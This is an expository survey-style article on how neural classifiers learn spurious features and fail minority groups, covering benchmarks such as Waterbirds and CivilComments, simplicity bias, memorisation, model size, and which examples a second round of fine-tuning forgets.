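# What a classifier keeps and loses when it is fine-tuned on rebalanced data: minority groups and spurious correlations

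## Groups, spurious features and two rounds of training

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or online comments, into a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks. A training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights step by step until its answers match the labels on a set of examples. Lopsided examples tend to produce a lopsided sorting rule. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and nearly every camel on sand, a network can reach high accuracy from the ground alone, and it will then misclassify a cow on a beach. One common repair is to fine-tune the network, which means training it further, on data in which the rare combinations are as frequent as the usual ones. This often helps, sometimes a great deal, but fine-tuned networks have also kept the old shortcut or begun to misclassify examples they used to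 get right. Much research since about 2018 has tried to find out when each of these outcomes occurs.

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), which describes every example by its class label and one other attribute, such as the background of a photograph. A *group* is all the examples that share both, so two labels and two attribute values make four groups. A *minority group*, such as cows on sand, is small in the training data, usually because its attribute rarely occurs with its label. A *spurious feature*, such as the ground, predicts the label in the training data but not across all groups, while a *core feature*, such as the animal's shape, predicts it in every group. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task, so grass would be a core feature for a program that has to recognise pasture.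 In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) list other names for the same problem, including simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unrelated cues), and complain that the communities behind these terms mostly cite their own members.

Ordinary training is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). Given n training examples with inputs x and labels y, it looks for the weights θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

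$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the label. Every example counts equally, so a group counts in proportion to its size. The usual score has the same property. If group g makes up a share p of the data and the network classifies a fraction a of it correctly, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g p_g\,a_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g a_g .$$

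Both refer to test data that the network has not seen in training.

The two numbers can differ widely, as they do on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds. Its four groups make up 73%, 4%, 22% and 1% of the training data, according to LaBonte, Hill and colleagues in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained a network on Waterbirds with ERM and reported its test accuracy on each group. The table shows these figures alongside the scores of a hypothetical classifier that uses only the background.

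| Group | Share of training data | Background-only rule | ERM (Kumar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 0% | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 0% | 57.3% |
| Average, weighted by training shares | | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| Worst group | | 0% | 57.3% |

The background-only rule scores 95% without using any information about the birds. Kumar's network learned something about birds, since it classifies most images with misleading backgrounds correctly, but on waterbirds on land it is little better than chance. This barely affects the average because the group makes up only 1.2% of the training data. Getting every one of its images wrong would lower the average by at most 1.2 points.

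Average accuracy also depends on how the test groups are weighted. In the Waterbirds test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. A plain average over this set gives Kumar's network 85.8% instead of 97.0%. Sagawa and colleagues weight the test groups by their training shares in their averages, and anyone who compares two papers has to check that both did so.

### The four standard benchmarks

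Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds so that they could control a spurious feature, the background. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs, labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds, and pasted the cut-outs onto scenes of ocean, lake or forest. In the training set, 95% of the images in each class have the matching background. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, and the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men in its training set are blond, so a classifier can use gender as a shortcut.

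The other two benchmarks consist of text. CivilComments contains online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. Comments that mention a demographic identity, such as a race or a religion, are toxic about twice as often as the rest (16.4% against 7.9%). In MultiNLI, each example is a pair of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Because of how crowdworkers wrote the data, the answer is "contradiction" in 76% of examples whose second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", against 30% of the others. The counts below come from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025).

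| Benchmark | Label | Spurious feature | Training examples | Small groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird or waterbird | land or water background | 4,795 | waterbirds on land (56), landbirds on water (184) |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 162,770 | blond men (1,387) |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of an identity | 269,038 | toxic comments without an identity (12,731) |
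| MultiNLI | entailment, contradiction or neither | negation word | 206,175 | entailment with negation (1,521), neither with negation (1,992) |

CivilComments fits the scheme least well. Hill and colleagues count the smaller group within each class as a minority, so the non-toxic comments that mention an identity are also a minority group, even though there are 90,337 of them, a third of the data.

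With ERM, Sagawa and colleagues obtained 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI. For CivilComments, *Let Samples Speak* (2025) lists 92.3% on average and 57.1% for the worst group.

These baselines are less reliable than they look. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, also used plain ERM and reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. They tried fifty combinations of training settings and kept the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. A reported gain of 25 points over ERM may therefore be a gain over an untuned ERM model.

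Waterbirds also has known errors. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found landbirds labelled as waterbirds because of similar species names, and backgrounds that already contained other birds. After they corrected the labels and removed the images with those backgrounds, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 60% in Sagawa and colleagues. The label corrections may not explain the whole difference, because tuning alone gave Idrissi and colleagues a large improvement on the uncorrected images. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) also shows errors in the background labels, with some scenes labelled "water" that are mostly vegetation or sand. The corrected version has not replaced the original. Hill and colleagues mention the errors but keep the standard labels, while *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally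 Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports scores on the corrected set separately.

CivilComments has two versions, both using the data split from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for shifts between training and test data. One version merges all identities into a single yes-or-no attribute, which gives the four groups that Hill and colleagues use. The other keeps eight identities separate and pairs each with each of the two labels, which gives sixteen groups that overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Hill and colleagues name *Just Train Twice* (2021) among the papers that use this finer version, and *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still scores its models on the sixteen groups. The worst score among sixteen narrow groups will usually be lower than the worst among four broad ones, so a worst-group score from one version is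 a poor guide to a score from the other.

The four benchmarks also may not all test reliance on spurious features. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) trained two models on each benchmark, one with ERM and one with extra weight on small groups, which penalises use of the spurious feature. They then computed the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' likelihoods for the labels of the worst test group. This value is high when the task is hard because of the spurious feature. It was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 1.00 for CivilComments and −0.15 for MultiNLI.

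The MultiNLI figure is less surprising given that only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so the shortcut applies to few examples. Results on MultiNLI are therefore weak evidence about spurious features in general. Bell and colleagues also found that rankings of methods do not carry over well between benchmarks. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

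CivilComments is the benchmark closest to an everyday harm. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a toxicity classifier was right on only 44.0% of the non-toxic comments in the "black" identity group and 60.1% of those in the "muslim" group. It therefore called 56% of the harmless comments in the first group toxic. In a moderation system, people who write about being Black, or about Black people, would have their harmless posts removed or held for review, and a respectable average accuracy would give the platform no reason to investigate. In medicine, such errors harm patients. Delzer and Bender describe a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on markers printed on the images, which differed between hospitals, as did the frequency of pneumonia. Such a network is most likely to miss pneumonia in patients at hospitals where the disease is rare.

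### From the first round to the second

In most of this work, the repair takes two rounds of training. The *first round* is ERM on the original, imbalanced training set. Researchers usually start this round from a pretrained model, ResNet-50 for images or BERT for text. ResNet-50 was trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and BERT on books and Wikipedia. The *second round* trains the same model further on another dataset, which can be new data, a part of the training set that the researchers held back, or the original training set in different proportions.

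Before the second round, the researchers rebalance the data by dropping examples from large groups, drawing small groups more often, or giving errors on small groups more weight in the loss. A *class-balanced* dataset has equal numbers from each class, while a *group-balanced* one has equal numbers from each group, which is a stricter condition. Balancing only the classes of Waterbirds still leaves about nineteen waterbirds on water for every waterbird on land. Training then continues from the first-round weights, either in the whole network or only in its final layer (last-layer retraining). Finally, the researchers measure accuracy on each group separately.

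The source of the second dataset can affect its group balance. Hill and colleagues hold back 20% of the training data for Waterbirds and use half of the validation set for the other three benchmarks. Earlier work often used half of the validation set for Waterbirds too. But Sagawa and colleagues had split each class in that set evenly between the two backgrounds, to have enough rare examples to measure. Anyone who retrains on it therefore gets a much better group balance than in the training set, even without rebalancing the data.

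In Kumar's experiment, sampling equally from the four groups, using true group labels, raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 57.3% to 85.8% and on landbirds on water from 77.8% to 89.7%. Accuracy on the two large groups fell, from 99.7% to 96.8% for landbirds on land and from 93.6% to 91.9% for waterbirds on water. The average weighted by training shares fell from 97.0% to 95.3%, while the plain average over the test set rose from 85.8% to 92.3%. Whether balancing brings a small loss or a clear gain in average accuracy therefore depends on the mix of groups the classifier is expected to encounter.

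These figures come from a single run on one dataset. Kumar also restarted from the ImageNet network instead of continuing from the first-round weights. A restart can show the value of balance but not forgetting, because the new network had learned nothing from the first round.

### What "forgotten" and "retained" can mean

When researchers write that a network has forgotten or retained something after a second round of training, they may mean individual examples. A *forgotten example* is a training example that the model once classified correctly and no longer does. Researchers can find these by running the old training set through the network before and after fine-tuning and comparing the predictions.

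They may instead mean a group's accuracy on new data. Accuracy on blond men the network has never seen can rise or fall, regardless of how accuracy changes on the 1,387 in the training set. Measuring it requires test images with group labels.

Retention may also refer to the shortcut. *Bias transfer* is when a model still relies on a spurious feature after fine-tuning on new data, so retention is bad here, though it is good for examples and group accuracy. A direct test is to keep the bird in an image and swap the background. Papers often print heat maps instead, which mark the parts of an image that most influence the answer. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues and *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) both show maps in which the emphasis moves onto the bird after fine-tuning. These maps suggest that the model relies less on the background, but they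 cover only a few pictures and don't measure how often the background still changes the decision.

A network trained on Waterbirds can fit every training example yet still rely on the shortcut and do poorly on a minority group, even before a second round of training begins. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network classified 100% of the training images correctly in every group, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but it classified only 60.0% of new waterbirds on land correctly.

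Kumar blurred every training image enough to destroy fine detail but not coarse structure or colour, then tested a fully trained network on the results. The network's predictions changed for 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. In the minority groups they changed for about 70% of the images, including 39 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Because there are only two classes, any correct prediction that changed in these groups became the one that matched the background. The most likely explanation is that the network had memorised details of these particular images and otherwise relied on the background. However, blurring also damages the image of the bird, so swapping the backgrounds would give cleaner evidence.

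A second round of training can change each of these separately. For example, one of the errors that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected was a picture of a landbird on land labelled "waterbird". A network that has memorised the picture with this label outputs "waterbird" and is scored as correct. If fine-tuning makes the network rely on the bird's shape, its output changes to "landbird", and the picture is counted as forgotten even though the network has improved.

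Worst-group accuracy can also rise without the network relying any less on the background. Suppose fine-tuning only made the network more likely to answer "waterbird". Accuracy on waterbirds on land would rise from its low starting point, while accuracy on landbirds on water would fall. For a while, worst-group accuracy would rise too, but changing the background would still affect the network as much as before.

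## Why ordinary training fails minority groups

A network trained with ERM usually does badly on minority groups by the end of the first round. The groups' small size accounts for only part of this failure.

### What a 1% group adds to the average

Most classifiers train on the log loss, which is −log of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. An untrained network that assigns 1/2 to each of two labels has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, on every example. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so they contribute 0.008 to the average loss. Training lowers this average by moving the weights against its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The gradient is also an average over examples, so this group contributes only about 1.2% of each of the first steps.

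Suppose the network now learns to read the background and nothing else, and assigns probability q to the type of bird that usually goes with it. Background and bird match in 95% of the training images, which makes the average loss

$$L(q) = -0.95\,\log q \;-\; 0.05\,\log(1-q).$$

This is lowest at q = 0.95, where it equals 0.199. The network has shed 71% of its initial loss from the background alone.

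At that point, the two minority groups supply three quarters of the remaining loss, because each image with a misleading background has a loss of 3.0, against 0.05 for each of the others. Under the log loss, each example pushes on the network's output with a force proportional to the probability assigned to the wrong label. The large groups push the network to rely more on the background with a total force of 0.95 × 0.05 (their share of the images times that probability), and the minority groups push it to rely less on the background with a total force of 0.05 × 0.95, so the two forces cancel. All four groups still push the network to rely more on the bird's shape, which predicts the label in each of them.

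Averaging alone therefore can't explain the failure. In the first training step, the pull towards the bird's shape is slightly stronger than the pull towards the background (0.50 against 0.45), because the background predicts the wrong label in the minority groups. A network that could learn both features equally easily would learn the bird's shape at least as fast as the background.

### Simple features come first

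Networks learn some features more easily than others. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how far this goes, using artificial data in which several features predict the label. They defined a feature as simpler if the boundary needed to separate the classes has fewer straight pieces. A linear feature needs a single cut-off, with one class above it and the other below. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cut-offs.

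One of their datasets had a linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. To find out which ones a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link with the label but keeps its overall distribution. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slab features together changed neither accuracy nor confidence. The same networks could learn the slab features, reaching 100% accuracy with them once the linear feature was removed.

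The result also held for images with a handwritten digit above a photograph, where zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Four networks, including ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, used only the digit, even though GoogLeNet could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when there were no digits.

These datasets contain no minority groups, because the simple feature always predicts the label. Shah and colleagues therefore made the linear feature uninformative for 10% of the examples. A classifier using only that feature could then reach at most 95% accuracy, while one using a set of seven-slab features could still reach 100%. The networks again used only the linear feature and scored 94% to 95% on new data. Their training accuracy was between 98% and almost 100%, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new data.

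The effect is milder on Waterbirds, so total reliance on the simplest feature looks like an extreme case. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) trained a ResNet-50 and used images of landbirds on land to test it. Every few passes through the training data, they ran the bird and the background through the network separately. Its output settled much sooner for the background than for the bird. But Kumar's ERM network still classified most minority images correctly, so it had not ignored the bird.

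Fazla and Hashemi also derived a condition under which the spurious feature comes first. If α is the share of examples in the majority groups, and β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, the condition is

$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c .$$

When this condition holds, the expected loss early in training falls below log 2 for majority examples and rises above log 2 for minority examples, so the network becomes worse on the minority than it was before training. On Waterbirds, 2α − 1 is 0.9, which is also the ratio of the two pulls in the first step, so the background needs to be only about 11% stronger than the bird for the condition to hold. The proof approximates the network's output as linear in its weights.

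Fazla and Hashemi leave "strength" undefined. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) define a spurious feature in linear regression as simple if its variance is large in the direction in which it varies most. For instance, a background that changes many pixels in one consistent way, such as from blue to green, would be simple. Bombari and Mondelli also proved that when the penalty on large weights is chosen to minimize test loss on data like the training data, the model still relies partly on the spurious feature, so tuning for average performance can preserve a shortcut.

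How widely these findings apply depends on what counts as a feature. Earlier demonstrations used half-artificial images because features are easier to define there, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They defined features rigorously and established simplicity bias under that definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The bias can also do harm where there is no shortcut. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), a network can be less accurate on one group even in balanced data if that group's examples are more complex for the network than those of other groups.

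### How a network memorises the exceptions

A network that first learns to rely on the background can still learn to use the bird itself. The minority examples have the largest losses at that point, so training on them favours features of the bird. But if the network memorises those examples, their losses shrink and this effect can disappear.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* with simulated data modelled on the cows and camels. The background agreed with the animal in 90% of the training examples, and they multiplied its signal by five so that the model would learn it first. When the data contained only these two features, the model later shifted to using the animal and did well on every group. When each example also had its own random details, the model used those details to fit the examples where the background and animal disagreed.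 The training loss fell to zero, so no error remained to push the model towards using the animal.

But a large model could instead use the core feature and memorise the examples for which that feature gives the wrong label. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains why an overparameterised model, one with more than enough weights to fit every training example, may not do this. Its argument for a linear classifier is as follows.

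1. Each input consists of a core feature, a spurious feature and a very large number of random noise values. With so many values, the noise of any two examples is almost uncorrelated. The classifier can add a multiple of one example's noise to its weights, which corrects its answer on that example and leaves the others nearly unchanged. This is memorisation.
2. Since the classifier can do this for any example, many different settings of the weights reach zero training error. Gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the one with the smallest squared length, ‖w‖², among those that classify every example with a fixed margin.
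3. Each memorised example adds to ‖w‖², so training favours a rule that leaves few exceptions.
4. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority examples. A classifier that uses a noisy core feature has to memorise a constant fraction of all n examples, from every group.

The two costs are

$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2},$$

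where n_min is the number of minority examples, σ² is the typical squared length of an example's noise, and the γs are constants. When n_min is a small enough part of n, the spurious rule is cheaper. On Waterbirds, for comparison, the background leaves 240 exceptions among 4,795 images. A rule based on the bird would have to misread fewer than 5% of all images to leave fewer.

New examples have different noise, so the memorised corrections don't help and only the spurious rule remains. Sagawa and colleagues proved that the worst-group error can reach two thirds or more when minority examples are very rare (at most one in 2,001) and the core feature is much noisier than the spurious one. A classifier trained without the noise values, and with extra weight on small groups, can keep this error below one quarter.

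They also ran simulations with 3,000 examples, 10% of them in minority groups. The worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. When they replaced the spurious feature with noise, or made the groups equal in size, the large models did better than the small ones. Their theory assumes that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one, which they acknowledge may not be true of real data. Bayat and colleagues' version assumes only that the model learns the spurious feature faster.

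*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* reports an attempt to locate the memorised examples inside a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Switching off at most three channels (sets of weights that respond to one visual pattern) changed training accuracy by up to 12 points in the minority groups but by no more than 2.2 points in the large groups. Test accuracy stayed relatively stable, as expected if these channels store individual images. But the network classified only 48% of its training images of landbirds on water correctly, so it had not memorised most of them.

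A model can fail on minority groups without memorising anything. With plain ERM, Sagawa and colleagues found worst-group errors above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds at every model size, including models too small to fit all the training data. Minimising average error when an easy shortcut is available is enough to make those small models fail. Memorisation explains why a large model can keep the shortcut even when errors on small groups are given more weight.

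### The order of learning

If a network fits the exceptions last, a short training run may end before it fits them. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tracked BERT as they fine-tuned it on MultiNLI. They studied a shortcut based on word overlap. When the second sentence repeats words from the first, the answer is usually "entailment". Only 727 of the 393,000 training pairs had full word overlap and a different answer.

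Minority examples here are those with at least 80% overlap and no entailment. Their training loss took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. Average accuracy levelled off around epoch 5, but accuracy on minority examples outside the training set kept improving until around epoch 10, so stopping when the average levels off is too early for the minority.

In those later epochs, BERT also improved on examples it had not seen, so it was not only memorising. It scored 62.5% on HANS, a test set designed to defeat the overlap shortcut, compared with 53.8% in earlier work that used fewer epochs. Tu and colleagues then removed training examples that contradicted the shortcut, starting with those that had the most overlap. After they removed 6.4%, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, whereas removing the same number of random examples did not lower their scores.

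The model also needs enough exceptions to learn the pattern they share. In a dataset of paired questions from Quora, 247 examples contradicted a similar shortcut, but the pattern was subtler because it depended on word order. BERT scored 36.1% on the matching test set, below the 40.6% scored by the same network without pretraining. Longer training can also make worst-group accuracy collapse when small classes receive extra weight.

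*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a more detailed theory of this order of learning for a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes each step on a small random batch of examples. Each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values are equal, which no linear rule can compute. The third value is the spurious feature, and it agrees with the label in all but a share λ of the examples, the minority.

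After a very short phase in which the signs of the weights line up, both features grow by a roughly constant factor per step. The spurious feature has a large head start because the term that starts its growth is larger by a factor of about √d. The network soon classifies the majority examples with a wide margin, so their gradients shrink exponentially, and most of the signal for learning the core feature is lost. If λ falls faster than 1/log d as d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. Without the spurious feature, the same amount of data would have been enough to learn the core feature.

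A constant minority share changes the outcome. In a simplified model with one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the spurious feature settles at a margin γ*, after which the core feature grows at a rate R:

$$\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}, \qquad R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^* .$$

For λ = 0.05, the margin corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, the same 95% confidence at which the background-only rule on Waterbirds settled. The core feature grows at a rate of 0.28 when the minority share is 5% and 0.09 when it is 1%, so it takes about three times as long to grow by the same factor at 1%. It eventually overtakes the spurious feature. In simulations of the full network with larger minority shares, several neurons learned the core feature around step 500, while others kept the spurious one. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had already reported that separate subnetworks form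 for the two features and that spurious features persist after the core features are fully learned. Last-layer retraining depends on the network having learned the core features.

The theory assumes that the network sees new examples at every step, so it can't memorise any. In ordinary training, the network sees the same examples many times and may memorise the exceptions before it has learned the core feature as well as the spurious one. That would stop the slow recovery that the theory predicts when the minority share is constant.

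The choice of optimiser may also matter. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares SGD on similar artificial data with Adam, a common alternative that adapts the step size for each weight. Models trained with Adam learned the core features more fully and relied less on the spurious ones. This probably doesn't always hold, since Shah and colleagues found that models trained with several different optimisers relied entirely on the simplest feature.

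### The wider spread of minority features

Groups also differ in how widely their examples scatter inside the network. The layer before the last turns each example into a list of numbers, its feature vector z, and the last layer separates the classes with a flat boundary. For each group g, with n_g examples and mean vector z̄_g, LaBonte and colleagues computed the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}(z_i - \bar z_g)(z_i - \bar z_g)^{\top}.$$

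The *spectral norm* of this matrix is its largest eigenvalue, which equals the variance of the feature vectors along the direction in which they spread most. For each class, they divided the minority group's spectral norm by the majority group's. They did this for three training runs on each of the four benchmarks, using the class-balancing method that worked best on each dataset.

The ratio was at least one in every class and every run, except for one run on CelebA. Comparisons across classes were less regular, as a majority group in one class could have a larger spectral norm than a minority group in another. In most cases, the class with the highest ratio also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups, and this was true in every run on CelebA and CivilComments.

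A wider spread can cause errors even when the group's centre is on the correct side of the boundary. Suppose the features follow a bell curve centred two units from the boundary. With a standard deviation of one unit across the boundary, 2.3% of the examples fall on the wrong side, and with two units, 15.9% do. But the spectral norm doesn't show whether the widest direction crosses the boundary or runs along it. Small samples also tend to exaggerate the largest eigenvalue, which may inflate the figure for the 56 waterbirds on land, though hardly for the 90,337 non-toxic comments that mention an identity. LaBonte and colleagues say only that the imbalance may worsen the disparities.

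The position of the centre matters too. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a formula for the worst-group error from the groups' mean feature vectors. In the usual case, where the minority is the worst group, it is

$$E = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac12\, r_s m_s - \tfrac12\, r_c m_c\right).$$

Here m_s measures how far apart the means are between groups with the same label, and m_c measures how far apart they are between groups with different labels but the same spurious attribute. The terms r_s and r_c measure how closely the last layer's weights align with these two differences, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The error grows when the last layer relies on the spurious direction and shrinks when it relies on the core direction. The formula assumes that all groups share one covariance matrix, so it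 leaves out the differences in spread that LaBonte and colleagues measured.

### Whether larger models make it worse

If the memorisation argument is right, larger models should do worse on minority groups because they can memorise more. Sagawa and colleagues tested this with a loss that gives each group equal total weight. On CelebA, they varied the width of a small ResNet from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on test data, while the networks wide enough to fit every training example exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained linear classifiers on varying numbers of random combinations of features from a pretrained network. The best classifier used 90 combinations and had a worst-group error of 26.6%. Among the classifiers that fitted all the training data, the lowest worst-group error was 42.4%.

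By contrast, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) later found no case in which larger networks trained with plain ERM did worse on the worst group (*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*). On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Networks trained from scratch didn't improve with size. Tu and colleagues also found that a larger pretrained model did better on HANS, where accuracy was 62.5% for BERT's base version (110 million weights) and 71.4% for the large one (340 million).

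LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 to 101 million weights and found that the benefit of a larger model depended on how the classes were balanced. With a suitable method, worst-group accuracy rose with size by up to 12 points among models that fitted all the training data and by up to 40 points among those that did not. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, it stayed level or fell as size increased, and it fell most on CivilComments. The benefit also depended on architecture. On CelebA, balancing raised the accuracy of ResNets of all sizes, but larger ones gained no more than smaller ones.

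| Study | Training | Effect of a larger model on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | small groups weighted up | worse |
| Sagawa and colleagues | plain ERM | poor at every size |
| Sagawa and colleagues | large groups cut to the size of the smallest | better |
| Pham and colleagues | plain ERM, pretrained | better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, level on CelebA |
| Pham and colleagues | plain ERM, from scratch | level |
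| LaBonte and colleagues | pretrained, no balancing or an unsuitable method | level or worse |
| LaBonte and colleagues | pretrained, suitable class balancing | mostly better |

These findings conflict less than they seem to. LaBonte and colleagues describe the 2020 result as one about ordinary training (ERM) on imbalanced classes, but increasing model size did harm only when small groups were given extra weight. Extra weight makes each exception to the spurious correlation count more but doesn't add more exceptions. A linear classifier that can fit every example ends up with the same minimum-norm solution regardless of how much weight each example gets.

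Removing majority examples until the groups are balanced makes the background misleading in half of the images, so a network can no longer rely on the background and memorise only a few exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced CelebA in this way, keeping 3.4% of its training images, larger networks did better both on the worst group and on average. The worst-group error of a large network fell to 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the narrowest network trained on all the images with a reweighted loss.

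## Which old examples a second round of training erases

A network that classifies its whole training set correctly after the first round of training can misclassify some of those examples during the second. In experiments, networks forget some kinds of minority example early but retain others almost as long as ordinary examples. Early forgetting might be expected for minority examples in general, because the network often fits them last and memorises them one at a time.

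### Forgetting within a single round

Networks forget examples even when the training data stays the same. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, checked the network's answer on each example every time it came up in training. A *forgetting event* occurs when the network misclassifies an example that it classified correctly the time before. An *unforgettable example* is one that the network learns and never misclassifies afterward.

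In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the training examples were unforgettable in all five training runs. In CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, only 31.3% were. The number of forgetting events per example was similar from run to run, with an average correlation of 0.89. Toneva and colleagues then changed the labels of 20% of the CIFAR-10 images at random. The network forgot these images most often, and none of them was unforgettable. But it also kept forgetting correctly labelled images with unusual features, so using the count alone to remove labelling errors could also remove valid but uncommon images, which anyone who cares about minority groups would want to keep.

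When a pretrained network is fine-tuned, the images it forgets vary more from run to run. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) tracked every training image while fine-tuning two networks on retinal scans and on photographs of 200 bird species. It summarised each image's record as a rate of forgetting, and the rank correlation of these rates between runs was 0.37 to 0.59. On the scans, two runs of the same architecture agreed better (0.45 and 0.59) than a convolutional network and a transformer did with each other (0.30), so what a network forgets depends partly on its architecture. Only 0.1% to 0.8% of images declined steadily from right to wrong. The networks usually classified forgotten images correctly again at some point, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence of a permanent loss.

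Toneva and colleagues also tried an early version of a second round of training by splitting 10,000 CIFAR-10 images into two random halves and training a network on each in turn, 20 epochs (passes through the data) at a time. While the network trained on one half, it forgot some of the other, although both came from the same source. They then repeated the experiment with the unforgettable images in one half and the forgettable ones in the other. Training on the unforgettable half made the network forget many of the forgettable images, more than with a random split, while training on the forgettable half hardly affected the unforgettable images. Unusual images seem to contain enough typical features to keep the network from forgetting typical images, but typical images don't seem to protect unusual ones in the same way.

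### Second-split forgetting time

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, turned this kind of test into a measurement for individual examples. They divided a training set at random into two equal halves, A and B. They trained a network on A until it classified all of A correctly, then continued from those weights on B alone. After every epoch they recorded its predictions on A. If ŷᵢᵗ is the prediction for example i after epoch t, the two measurements are

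$$\text{learning time}_i = \min\{t^* : \hat y_i^{\,t} = y_i \ \text{for all } t \ge t^*\} \quad \text{(training on A)},$$

$$\text{forgetting time}_i = \min\{t^* : \hat y_i^{\,t} \ne y_i \ \text{for all } t \ge t^*\} \quad \text{(then training on B)}.$$

The full names are *first-split learning time* and *second-split forgetting time*. An example that the network still classifies correctly at the end has no forgetting time.

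Maini and colleagues wanted to separate three reasons an example can be hard. A *mislabelled* example has a wrong label, which they assigned at random. A *rare* example belongs to a subpopulation with only a few members in the dataset. A *complex* example belongs to a subpopulation that takes a more complicated rule, or more data, to learn, even if it is common. They deliberately left this definition loose. In artificial data containing all three, the network took about as long to learn the rare examples as the complex ones. In the second round of training, it forgot the mislabelled examples quickly and the rare ones slowly, and it kept the complex ones.

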